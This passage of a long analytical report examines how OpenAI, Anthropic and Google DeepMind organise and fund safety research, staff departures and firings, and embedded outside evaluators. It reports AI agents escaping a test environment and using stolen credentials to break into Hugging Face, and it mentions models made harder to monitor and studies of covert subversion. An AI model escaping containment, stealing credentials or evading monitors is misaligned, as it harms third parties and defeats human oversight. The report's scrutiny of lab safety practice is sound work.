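The difference is large. Suppose that OpenAI had secured 100,000 chips by July 2023 and that its total then doubled every year (both numbers are invented). A team that gets a fraction *f* of the original chips in year *t* has this share of the company's total:

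*f* / 2ᵗ⁻¹.

| Interpretation | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent every year | 20,000 chips (20%) | 20,000 (10%) | 20,000 (5%) | 20,000 (2.5%) |
| 5 percent a year | 5,000 (5%) | 5,000 (2.5%) | 5,000 (1.3%) | 5,000 (0.6%) |
| 2 percent for three years, then the rest | 2,000 (2%) | 2,000 (1%) | 2,000 (0.5%) | 14,000 (1.8%) |

Even under the most generous interpretation of the promise, safety would have had a small share of the company's chips by the end. Under the least generous, OpenAI could have given the team 2 percent until disbanding it and still said that most of the promised compute was to come.

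Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never came close to getting 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If they are right, the team got less than most readers of the announcement would have expected. OpenAI never gave a schedule for providing the compute, so it is unclear whether it broke its promise. To make such a promise binding, a lab would have to publish an amount for each year and say which work counts.

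### Refused requests and Leike's resignation

OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter. Between budgets, researchers could ask for "flex" compute for new projects. According to Kahn's sources, executives routinely turned down Superalignment's flex requests. Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and others, including chief technology officer Mira Murati, took part in the decisions.

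The team still published research. In December 2023 it released experiments on using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one, the same problem that Anthropic's agents later worked on. But although the researchers had a problem, a deadline and a public mandate, they did not control their compute, and a source said the shortage held up their more ambitious ideas.

Five of the sources said the team's access to chips got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever, who sat on the board, voted to fire Sam Altman. Altman returned within days, but Sutskever never came back to work, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its chip requests. This fits O'Reilly and Tushman's finding that teams outside the ordinary departments did well only when their leader belonged to senior management.

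One source disagreed and said the shortage had troubled the team from the start. If that is right, a public pledge and a chief scientist as co-leader were together not enough to prevent it. All of these sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

Leike made a similar complaint under his own name when he resigned in May 2024. He wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He also wrote, as Fortune (2024) reported, that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities. By contrast, Sutskever, who had announced his departure a few days earlier, said he was confident that OpenAI would build AI that was both safe and beneficial.

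OpenAI told the roughly 25 people still on the team that it was disbanding the group and reassigning them. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, replied to Leike by describing a different approach to safety, with "a very tight feedback loop", rigorous testing and "harmony of safety and capabilities". In practice this meant more testing of models under development and less theoretical work on controlling much stronger ones. The argument for integrating safety with model development is respectable, but integration also changes what researchers study. Someone reassigned to test upcoming models is still doing safety work, but there may now be nobody working on how to control superintelligence.

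### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

The next two teams to close were advisory. Brundage's AGI Readiness team studied how well OpenAI and the outside world were prepared for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a single system about as capable as a person. When he left in October 2024, the team was disbanded and its members moved to other teams. Brundage wrote in his farewell post, *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, that neither OpenAI nor any other leading lab was ready for AGI. He accepted that a company needs some limits on what its staff publish, but said OpenAI's had become too much for him. His main complaint about autonomy was therefore about publication, while Leike's was about compute.

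The Mission Alignment team, led by Achiam, explained the company's mission to employees and the public. When the newsletter Platformer reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded the team, the company called the change a routine reorganisation. The six or seven members took other jobs at OpenAI, and Achiam became its chief futurist.

Neither team's main job was to test models, so closing them probably made little difference to whether a dangerous model passed its release tests. More likely, the company lost research on questions that no product team has a reason to ask, such as whether governments could cope with what it plans to build. Brundage could continue that research outside the company, with more freedom to publish but less inside knowledge.

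### The July 2026 merger and the dispute over Preparedness

Heidecke joined OpenAI in 2021 and took over Safety Systems in 2024. When he left, OpenAI also reorganised its safety teams, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026), which draws on a report in Wired. Chief research officer Mark Chen told staff in a memo that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice president of research and safety. Jain became interim head of Safety Systems. By Stan's count, this was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader.

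The same month, OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The agents were looking for information they needed for a task. Outside experts thought that the models might have crossed a danger threshold in OpenAI's own risk policy, according to Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has ...*

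In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness, the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models, at the end of July. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, the newspaper said that senior staff in existing teams had taken over its subject areas, with different people in charge of biology and cybersecurity. Nobody seems to have lost their job, and the company reportedly presented the change as streamlining before it sold shares to the public.

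OpenAI denied the Financial Times report, but the newspaper did not withdraw it. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told Constantin, adding that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain, now described as head of safety.

In both accounts, separate people lead separate subjects, so the accounts differ less than the headlines suggest. They disagree about whether those people still form a team, which matters if a danger involves more than one subject. Suppose a model can find security flaws and improve its own training code, and each ability is just below the level that would worry the person in charge of it. Someone has to consider the two together. Jain could do this if she has staff for it and sees all the results early enough. A combined risk assessment with one person's name on it would help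 show whether this happens, but an organisation chart would not be enough.

If Jain still reports to Glaese, a disagreement between safety and research now goes first to an executive who is responsible for both. Glaese can give a safety project chips from the research budget without another department's agreement. She can also decide that the chips are more useful elsewhere, possibly without anyone outside her organisation hearing of it. Under Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, she is likely to favour research if her superiors can measure research progress more easily than safety. This reporting line is also the opposite of the independent technical authority that investigators recommended to NASA after the loss of Columbia.

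### The October 2026 dismissals

In early October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI had asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to audit the incident, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR.

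Both men also worked on monitorability, which is how well people can follow a model's written reasoning and notice harmful plans in it. Wang co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

OpenAI said the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company called this a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations, but did not publish details.

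The researchers gave their side in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, and in posts on social media:

- Korbak said that OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. The letter adds that the company was still developing its policies for the investigation while he worked on it.
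- Wang said that OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had been given access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do. She opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.
- Balesni was negotiating commitments between companies to keep models monitorable. According to the letter, he kept his managers informed, discussed the work with board members and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. He believes that OpenAI fired all three "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation".

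All three denied leaking information for a 1 September article in The Information about a technique that made the Astra model harder to monitor. They argued that the leak had damaged their own efforts to get companies to limit such techniques.

OpenAI's "clear policies" and the letter's account of rules made "in real time" can both be partly true. A company may have a clear rule against sharing confidential material but no clear rule about what an employee may tell an auditor the company has invited. Dated copies of the policies, written reasons for each dismissal, and a comparison with how OpenAI treated other people who did the same things would help settle this. Wang's case may be quite different from the other two, since her account concerns an email inbox and not contact with outsiders.

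Without those documents, it is unclear whether OpenAI punished the researchers for their safety work or for misconduct. An employee who doesn't know which conversation with METR got Korbak fired has a reason to avoid all of them. Even if OpenAI was right about every violation, its silence about the details would make honest reporting riskier. The researchers asked the company to set out in writing how staff may work with outside safety organisations, which would make employees less afraid to do so, whoever is right about the alleged violations.

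The letter also warned that OpenAI might use the firings as an excuse to end its work with METR. OpenAI has not done so so far, and in November it announced agreements with four outside assessors, including METR.

### Robinson's resignation

David Robinson, who had led transparency work on the safety team, resigned in the same period with a different complaint. In an essay for The Atlantic, he wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error". According to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026), he argued that this approach inevitably produces failures, and that their stakes rise as AI becomes more capable.

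Robinson did not blame his colleagues, whom he described as smart, hard-working and trying to make good choices. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he thought the company was rushing from one launch to the next without enough care. He wanted AI firms to copy the nuclear industry's slow planning and layers of backup, so that one person's mistake could not cause a disaster. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring.

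If Robinson is right, neither moving safety staff between departments nor giving them more freedom to choose research topics would solve the problem, because the launch schedule would stay the same.

### Did the reorganisations weaken safety work?

Critics say OpenAI keeps dissolving the teams that might slow it down. Its defenders can answer that a separate team is easy to ignore, and that safety researchers have more effect when they work beside the people who train and release models. The record contains some support for each view.

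Superalignment, the critics' best-known example, had trouble getting compute while it was still a separate team. Being separate gave it a name, a mission and a public pledge, but executives outside the team controlled the chips. The case is strong evidence against relying on a promise of compute that the team itself cannot enforce, but weaker evidence that disbanding the team did the damage. Preparedness still existed when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, even by the Financial Times' account, so its closure cannot have caused the break-in.

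Two decisions after the July merger support the defenders' case, because a safety organisation with no influence would not have got either result. In August OpenAI restricted work on Astra on preliminary evidence alone. According to Constantin, around the end of September it shelved the launch of a new version of Astra that had failed the company's own safety tests.

But a lab can also cancel more launches because its models have become more dangerous. Suppose that one launch in ten fails a safety test and the lab acts on 80 percent of failures, so it stops 8 launches in 100. A year later the models are more capable and three launches in ten fail, but the lab acts on only half of the failures. It now stops 15 launches in 100, almost twice as many, even though the safety team has less authority. The Hugging Face break-in also meant that another accident would be more embarrassing, which could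 have made executives more careful under any structure.

OpenAI kept publishing after the merger. Its *Safety* page lists nine items between 7 October and 9 November 2026, including a system for tracking and stopping AI workloads and an explanation of how the company detects misaligned models. The list also includes a new cybersecurity model that OpenAI labels as a product, so a count of these items would mix safety research with products. Some of the research probably began before July.

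The reorganisations may have helped pre-release testing and harmed exploratory research. Testers need early access to a model and a quick route to the person who can delay its release, and integration can provide both. Exploratory research on systems that do not exist yet needs protection from deadlines. When Altman and Brockman answered Leike in 2024, they openly favoured testing current models.

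A later dispute suggests the same, though it was about research in general rather than safety. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was moving resources from experimental research to the language models behind ChatGPT, and that some researchers outside that core work could not get enough compute. Chen answered that long-term, foundational research still received most of the company's compute and investment. Both statements could be accurate if most of the foundational research is about language models. In that case, an exploratory safety project with no expected benefit to those models would compete for the remaining resources.

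### Why departures are a biased sample

Much of the case against OpenAI comes from former employees. Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) reports that nearly half of the company's AGI safety staff had left by August 2024. AI researchers change jobs often, so the figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many capabilities researchers left over the same months.

Those who leave and speak out are an even less typical group. Suppose 800 of 1,000 safety researchers think safety is improving and 200 think it is getting worse. If 5 percent of the optimists and 40 percent of the pessimists leave, 40 optimists and 80 pessimists go. If a tenth of the optimists who left and half of the pessimists who left then speak publicly, there will be 4 favourable accounts and 40 critical ones. About 91 percent of the accounts would be critical, although 80 percent of the original staff thought safety was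 improving.

The bias can also favour OpenAI. Until 2024 its exit agreements allowed it to take back a former employee's vested shares if that person criticised the company. Altman said he had not known about the provision, OpenAI had never used it, and the company was changing its paperwork. But people who feared losing their shares had a strong reason to keep quiet. If only 5 percent of the worried leavers in the example spoke, the public would hear 4 accounts on each side, and OpenAI would look much better to the public than it did to the critics inside.

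Current employees are also a biased sample, since those who most disliked the changes may have left, but their views are still useful. According to the dismissed researchers' letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed the petition Pacing the Frontier, which suggests that worry about the speed of development isn't limited to people who are leaving. An anonymous survey of all safety staff, like the one Boeing gave its authorized representatives in 2016, would be better evidence than petitions or resignations. OpenAI could repeat it before and after each reorganisation.

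### Evidence that would separate the two explanations

The most useful record would show how much compute went to each purpose and which requests managers refused. If integration works as its defenders say, former Superalignment researchers should have found it easier to get compute after joining larger teams. If it weakened their work, managers should have kept refusing requests, or the researchers should have stopped making them. The second possibility is easy to miss because requests that researchers never made would not appear in the record.

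Outsiders could also trace what the 25 or so reassigned people were working on a year later. They would judge each project by its research question rather than its team's name, since a "safety" group can work on products and a training group can do good safety research. If 20 of the 25 were still studying how to control more capable models, the programme would seem to have survived the end of the team, whereas if only five were, that would suggest the programme had ended too.

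For release decisions, OpenAI could record the date of each safety warning, who received it, what the safety staff recommended and what the company did. Integration should bring warnings to decision-makers earlier, ideally before a training run starts rather than in the week of a launch. The share of recommendations that managers accept would be more informative than the number of launches they stop, but it could also mislead, because staff who expect a refusal may recommend only what they think managers will accept.

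## Case record: Anthropic, Google DeepMind and outside evaluators inside labs

Seven former OpenAI employees, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, reports that they left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take AI safety seriously enough. Anthropic had a safety team before it had a product. Google, by contrast, had a large research organisation whose members mostly chose their own projects, and then it needed a product.

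### How Anthropic divides its research

Anthropic's 2023 essay *Core Views on AI Safety* divides the company's technical research into three kinds: capabilities research; "alignment capabilities" research, which develops ways to train models to be helpful, honest and harmless; and "alignment science", which tests whether those methods work. The essay compares the last two to a blue team that builds defences and a red team that attacks them.

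This division helps detect drift because it separates alignment work that improves the product from alignment work that may only bring bad news. Ines would be doing the first kind if she fixed her model's habit of ignoring long instructions, and the second if she investigated her suspicion that the model behaves better under test. If half of the red team moved to the blue team over a year, the number of "alignment researchers" would stay the same, so a lab has to count the two groups separately to notice the change.

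Researchers pursuing their own long-standing agendas lead much of Anthropic's safety work. Chris Olah, a co-founder, studied the internal activity of neural networks at Google Brain and OpenAI before continuing that work at Anthropic. Jan Leike joined about two weeks after leaving OpenAI in May 2024, to continue the work of his disbanded Superalignment team. Both men chose their problems years ago and joined a company that would fund the research. A new recruit to either team has probably accepted its agenda by applying, and has more freedom to choose methods than problems.

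Anthropic's societal impacts team, which studies how people use Claude and how it affects them, has an unusually open brief. One of its tools, Clio, groups conversations by topic without anyone having to read them one by one, and it exposed a network of accounts that were using Claude to write spam. This freedom is easy for Anthropic to grant because the team mainly needs data the company already has. The Verge reported in December 2025 that the team had nine members in a company of more than 2,000, so its freedom is weak evidence of how much freedom other researchers have.

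### A research agenda with deadlines

Management sets part of the agenda through the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's voluntary framework for limiting catastrophic risks. The first version, from September 2023, relied on if-then commitments, such as introducing stricter safeguards if a model became capable enough to help someone make a biological weapon. A researcher whose test showed a model had crossed such a threshold could therefore trigger expensive work that no product manager had asked for.

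In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) restructured the policy in version 3.0, arguing that the thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that they were safe, but the results were not strong evidence of danger either. Slower laboratory studies finished only after more powerful models had arrived. The company also thought that no lab could meet the strictest requirements alone and that governments had been slow to act. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry.

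Version 3.0 also introduced Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of current models every three to six months, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public but non-binding goals. The Roadmap is a clear example of a directed agenda. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in February 2026 the company decided to develop an internal method for finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards. The method had to match the combined efforts of the hundreds of outsiders in Anthropic's bug bounty programme by 1 January 2027. Researchers built an automated system and compared it with bounties that ran from 20 April to 11 September. Anthropic marked the goal complete on 6 October, almost three months early.

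The company chose the problem, the deadline and the comparison in advance, which made it harder to redefine success later. But it also judged, in its own report, whether the system had won. Goals like this suit dangers that a lab already knows about, since nobody can set a deadline for noticing a kind of failure that no one has imagined. The Roadmap leaves some room for exploration through "moonshot" projects on unconventional ways to secure the company's information, but management picked that subject too.

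The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, broadly welcomes the extra transparency. Its analysis, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, argues that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to make commitments it would not keep. It also notes that the Roadmap and Risk Reports still rely largely on Anthropic's own reporting.

Researchers still lost some leverage through the change. Someone with an alarming result could cite a rule in the old policy that required a response, but under the new policy she more often has to persuade her superiors that a response is worthwhile. The loss is smaller than it looks, because Anthropic could always rewrite the old rules. By 8 July 2026 it had revised version 3.0 four times, publishing each revision with the changes marked.

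Anthropic also has a policy for reporting noncompliance with the framework and protecting those who report it from retaliation. Its title suggests that it covers only breaches of the framework. If so, replacing commitments with non-binding goals also means that fewer complaints are protected, and a researcher who thinks a goal is too weak has no breach to report.

### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public, describes three arrangements meant to resist commercial pressure:

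- Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and its stated purpose, which is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.
- The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can generally elect and remove a majority of the board.
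- The seven co-founders jointly control a single special share that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

Suppose the board has seven seats and the trust fills four of them (an invented number). The founders can fill the other three even if every other shareholder objects. An investor who wanted to cut safety research to raise profits would therefore have to win over the trustees or the founders.

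These arrangements protect safety research from outside investors much better than from the founders. If the founders came to favour quick launches, the trust could replace a majority of the directors, but its trustees would first have to learn that something was wrong.

The legal duty is a weak check. Under Delaware law, directors satisfy it if their decision is informed, free of conflicts of interest and not plainly irrational. Only shareholders can sue to enforce it, and they must own at least 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. At a market value of $1 trillion, listing the company therefore lowered the threshold from $20 billion to $2 million, which some long-serving researchers could probably meet. They would still probably lose, because courts rarely find that a board acted irrationally.

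None of the three arrangements determines a researcher's daily work. The trustees choose directors, the directors oversee the chief executive, the chief executive appoints research leaders, and those leaders decide whether Ines gets the chips for her experiment. Employees other than the founders will receive a special class of share that carries votes only on limited matters. A Roadmap goal, her manager's review and the rules on publication will affect Ines far more than the trust does, unless the board supervises one of these directly.

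### Flotation, criticism and costly decisions

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. According to Nolan, the company was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of the first day, and its value later fell closer to $1 trillion. By then it had more than 5,000 employees.

When a company's shares trade publicly, staff can see how much bad news costs them. If a researcher owns $3 million in shares and her finding delays a launch and lowers the price by 1 percent, she loses $30,000. Anthropic seems aware of this problem for outside evaluators. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) includes among its conditions for independence that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. Safety researchers inside AI companies can hardly meet that standard while those companies pay much of their staff in shares. Giving safety staff more of their pay in cash would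 bring them closer to it.

Three former Anthropic employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. A spokesperson replied that Anthropic remained true to its vision of showing that careful AI development can succeed commercially. Steven Adler said that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic was the company most likely to cause a catastrophe. Adler used to work at OpenAI, so his remark is evidence of opinion in the field rather than of what happens inside Anthropic.

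The best-known departure is Jacob Coxon's. He resigned in September and spoke at a protest outside the company's headquarters on the day it went public. Coxon worked on pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model, not on safety. He thought it reckless to continue developing advanced AI at all. His resignation is evidence that this worry extends to people who make models more capable. It has little bearing on how freely Anthropic's safety researchers can work, because no amount of free time or protected compute for them would have answered his objection.

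Amodei can point to decisions that cost the company money. Anthropic had a working version of Claude in 2022 and held it back, months before ChatGPT made OpenAI famous. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that classifiers that block dangerous biological requests account for close to 5 percent of the cost of running some models. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that both Anthropic and OpenAI reported slowing their reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, after several incidents of AI misbehaviour in 2026.

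The latest example came 11 days after the flotation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for AI legislation and voluntary steps that Anthropic had taken toward them. In an essay published on 30 November, Amodei also announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the delay will last six weeks and that Amodei may extend it if he is not satisfied with progress by January.

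Postponing its main product is a real sacrifice for a newly listed company, so the delay is good evidence that Anthropic's leaders will make such sacrifices for precautions they consider necessary. It is weaker evidence about the influence of safety staff. The chief executive announced the pause and the condition for extending it, and the public record would look the same if his researchers had asked for six months.

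### Google Brain's market for chips

Google Brain, which began in 2011, was the best-known example of bottom-up research in AI. Its researchers had wide freedom to choose projects, and some of them helped invent the transformer, which Google published in 2017 and which nearly all current language models use. Yet OpenAI, with far less money, was the first to use the transformer to build very large language models.

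David Luan, who worked on language models at both companies, blamed the way Brain allocated compute. On the Latent Space podcast in 2024, he described an internal market where each researcher received credits to spend on chips. Anyone who wanted to train a giant model had to persuade 19 or 20 colleagues to give up their own work. OpenAI's leaders could decide to put most of the company's chips into one model.

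A small calculation shows how hard it is to assemble a large run this way. Suppose a researcher needs the credits of 19 colleagues, and each independently agrees with probability 0.8. All of them agree with probability

0.8¹⁹ ≈ 0.014,

or about once in 70 attempts, even though every one of them is fairly cooperative. Real colleagues influence each other, and a senior researcher could bargain, so the true odds were surely better. But as the number of people who must agree increases, an ambitious project becomes much harder to start.

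Luan's account is one person's recollection, and he had left both companies to run a start-up. If he is right, giving researchers equal control over compute favours small experiments over large ones, whatever the subject. A safety lab that relied only on personal quotas might get many studies of small models and none of the large training runs that some questions require. To avoid this, it could keep a modest quota for everyone and have a committee award a separate pool of chips to a few big safety projects.

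In April 2023 Google merged Brain with DeepMind, the London lab it had bought in 2014, and put DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, in charge. DeepMind was more used than Brain to assembling large teams around a chosen goal, as it had done for the Go-playing program AlphaGo and the protein-structure program AlphaFold. The merged lab's central project was Gemini, which Google built to compete with ChatGPT. A year later Google also moved its Responsible AI teams into Google DeepMind to bring them closer to the people building the models. OpenAI's leaders made a similar argument for integration when they disbanded the Superalignment team.

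### Publication limits at Google DeepMind

Google's researchers lost freedom over publication at about the same time as they lost freedom over projects. The Washington Post reported that in February 2023 Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, told staff that the company would share papers only after turning the work into products. In April 2025 the Financial Times described stricter rules at Google DeepMind. "Strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months, and researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing.

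A six-month delay does limited harm to a paper on a lasting question, such as whether a training method can hide a fault instead of removing it. The same delay can do more harm to a warning about a particular model, because people may do most of their use of that model within those six months.

Blocking a paper because it is embarrassing would be worse for rigour than delaying it. One current employee told the Financial Times that Google DeepMind had blocked research showing that Gemini was less capable or less safe than its rivals. The employee said the lab had also stopped a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT because publishing it might look hostile. A person close to the lab denied that it blocks papers about security vulnerabilities. Both sources are anonymous, and only a list of refused papers and the reasons for refusing them could settle the dispute.

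The lab does publish some negative results. Its interpretability team, which studies models' internal activity, had invested heavily in sparse autoencoders, a tool for breaking that activity into parts that people can label. In March 2025 the team reported that simpler methods were better at detecting harmful intent in users' requests, and that it would make the tool a lower priority. But the result reflected badly on a popular research method, not a Google product, so it does not contradict the employee's account.

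In an August 2024 post, Rohin Shah, Seb Farquhar and Anca Dragan described how Google DeepMind organised its safety research. Their group worked on catastrophic risks from very capable AI and had two parts. One studied alignment, including interpretability and ways to supervise models smarter than their supervisors. The other tested for dangerous capabilities and supported the company's risk policy. A separate team under Dragan handled the safety training of current Gemini models. This division gives researchers working on longer-term problems some protection from the demands of the next launch, while keeping them under the same leader as the Gemini team. How well it protects them depends on how often Dragan has to move them to Gemini work, which the company does not publish.

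### Access: METR at Anthropic and four assessors at OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to bring in embedded evaluators, who work inside a lab but for an outside organization, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. In October Anthropic announced that it had started giving METR employee-like access. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the team has six members. According to a Japanese report by 春夏冬 (2026), Anthropic gave METR's staff hardware, a place to work, and access to nearly the same tools and systems as its own risk assessors.

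OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with four organisations. Their tasks are narrower, and each organisation sees only what its task requires. Mowshowitz (2026) sets out many of the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Two of the assessors published their own terms, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

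| Evaluator and lab | Subject | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk team | Anthropic can redact but not veto |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | Six people for four months, selected models and training records, approved staff | Two reports, subject to redaction |
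| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model during training, records of its behaviour and of monitoring | Subject to redaction |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks with a few models, selected tests and transcripts | Nothing on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internal activity during training | Researchers on site with Goodfire's own software | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, some public findings |

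Transluce states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Critics have focused on whether assessors can talk to staff. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, who said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation.

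OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. The rule on contacts may still deter the people an assessor most needs to hear from. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October, and one of them said he was dismissed over his communication with METR. Employees with concerns may therefore not want the company to know that they have contacted an assessor.

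Employees matter because they can tell an outsider what a lab decided not to do, which its records may not show. If a manager quietly dropped a test that a model was failing, the files might contain only the remaining tests, but someone who had worked on the dropped test could quickly explain why it was missing.

### What evaluators may publish

All of these arrangements let the lab remove confidential information. The important differences are in what the evaluator can say about the removals and which findings it must keep private.

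METR's terms at Anthropic have become stronger. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) came out under earlier terms, which let Anthropic veto the whole document. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. Under the newer terms for embedded staff, Anthropic has no veto.

From August to October 2026, METR spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR reviewed training compute, staffing data, employee surveys and the performance of released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration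 to help from AI.

Readers can check only part of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep confidential information from other AI developers. METR could share its main conclusions freely, state that redactions had occurred and list important evidence it could not discuss. The redactions are more serious because much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers who might have interpreted it differently have to accept METR's judgment. The published estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks.

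The two METR publications show that redactions are a poor measure of openness. The lightweight review relied only on Anthropic's internal Risk Report, and the company had little to remove. The deeper study contained far more sensitive material. A lab could avoid redactions altogether by showing its evaluators nothing sensitive, but that would make it less open.

OpenAI's terms for Apollo let OpenAI request the removal of confidential material, including evidence for a conclusion, but usefully bar it from doing so simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. The rule is stricter for anything Apollo learns in conversation, which it can publish only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something, but the public would not know whether the missing information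 concerned a trivial detail or a dropped safety test.

The restriction on Transluce is potentially more damaging. Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can publish results only about released models. Suppose it found that OpenAI's tests detect deception in the released models but miss it in the internal one. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board would receive both findings, but the public report would include only the reassuring one about released models. Internal models also matter because they may be more capable than any released model, and they can do harm before release, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face.

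OpenAI can also ask for delays. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that the company wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay is sensible for a security flaw that an attacker could use, but there is much less reason to delay a finding that a lab's safety tests are unreliable. Even without deliberate delays, outside reviews arrive late. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, almost four months later.

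### Who pays and who chooses

An outside evaluator's independence depends on money as well as access. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, which supplies only compute, equipment and temporary workspace, but OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends. The consulting firm Accenture will also evaluate models at Anthropic. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), both companies say they expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Accenture also helps businesses deploy AI, so it has more reason than METR to stay on good terms with AI companies.

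Every lab so far has chosen its own evaluators. In the Gujarat trial, by contrast, plants had to accept an auditor picked at random and paid from a central pool. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. Until there is one, an evaluator who publishes something damaging cannot be sure the lab will renew the arrangement. Transluce takes no fee, but the promise of a broader assessment in early 2027 gives it a similar reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

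### What evaluators can check

Evaluators do their best work when a lab has made a definite claim. Apollo will assess four such claims, including that OpenAI's models have not tried to subvert their developers' safeguards during internal use. A single clear attempt in the records would disprove this claim, but finding none would be weaker evidence for it, because the monitors might have missed an attempt or Apollo might not have received the relevant records. To reduce this uncertainty, Apollo will also examine whether people could detect a model's reasoning about subversion.

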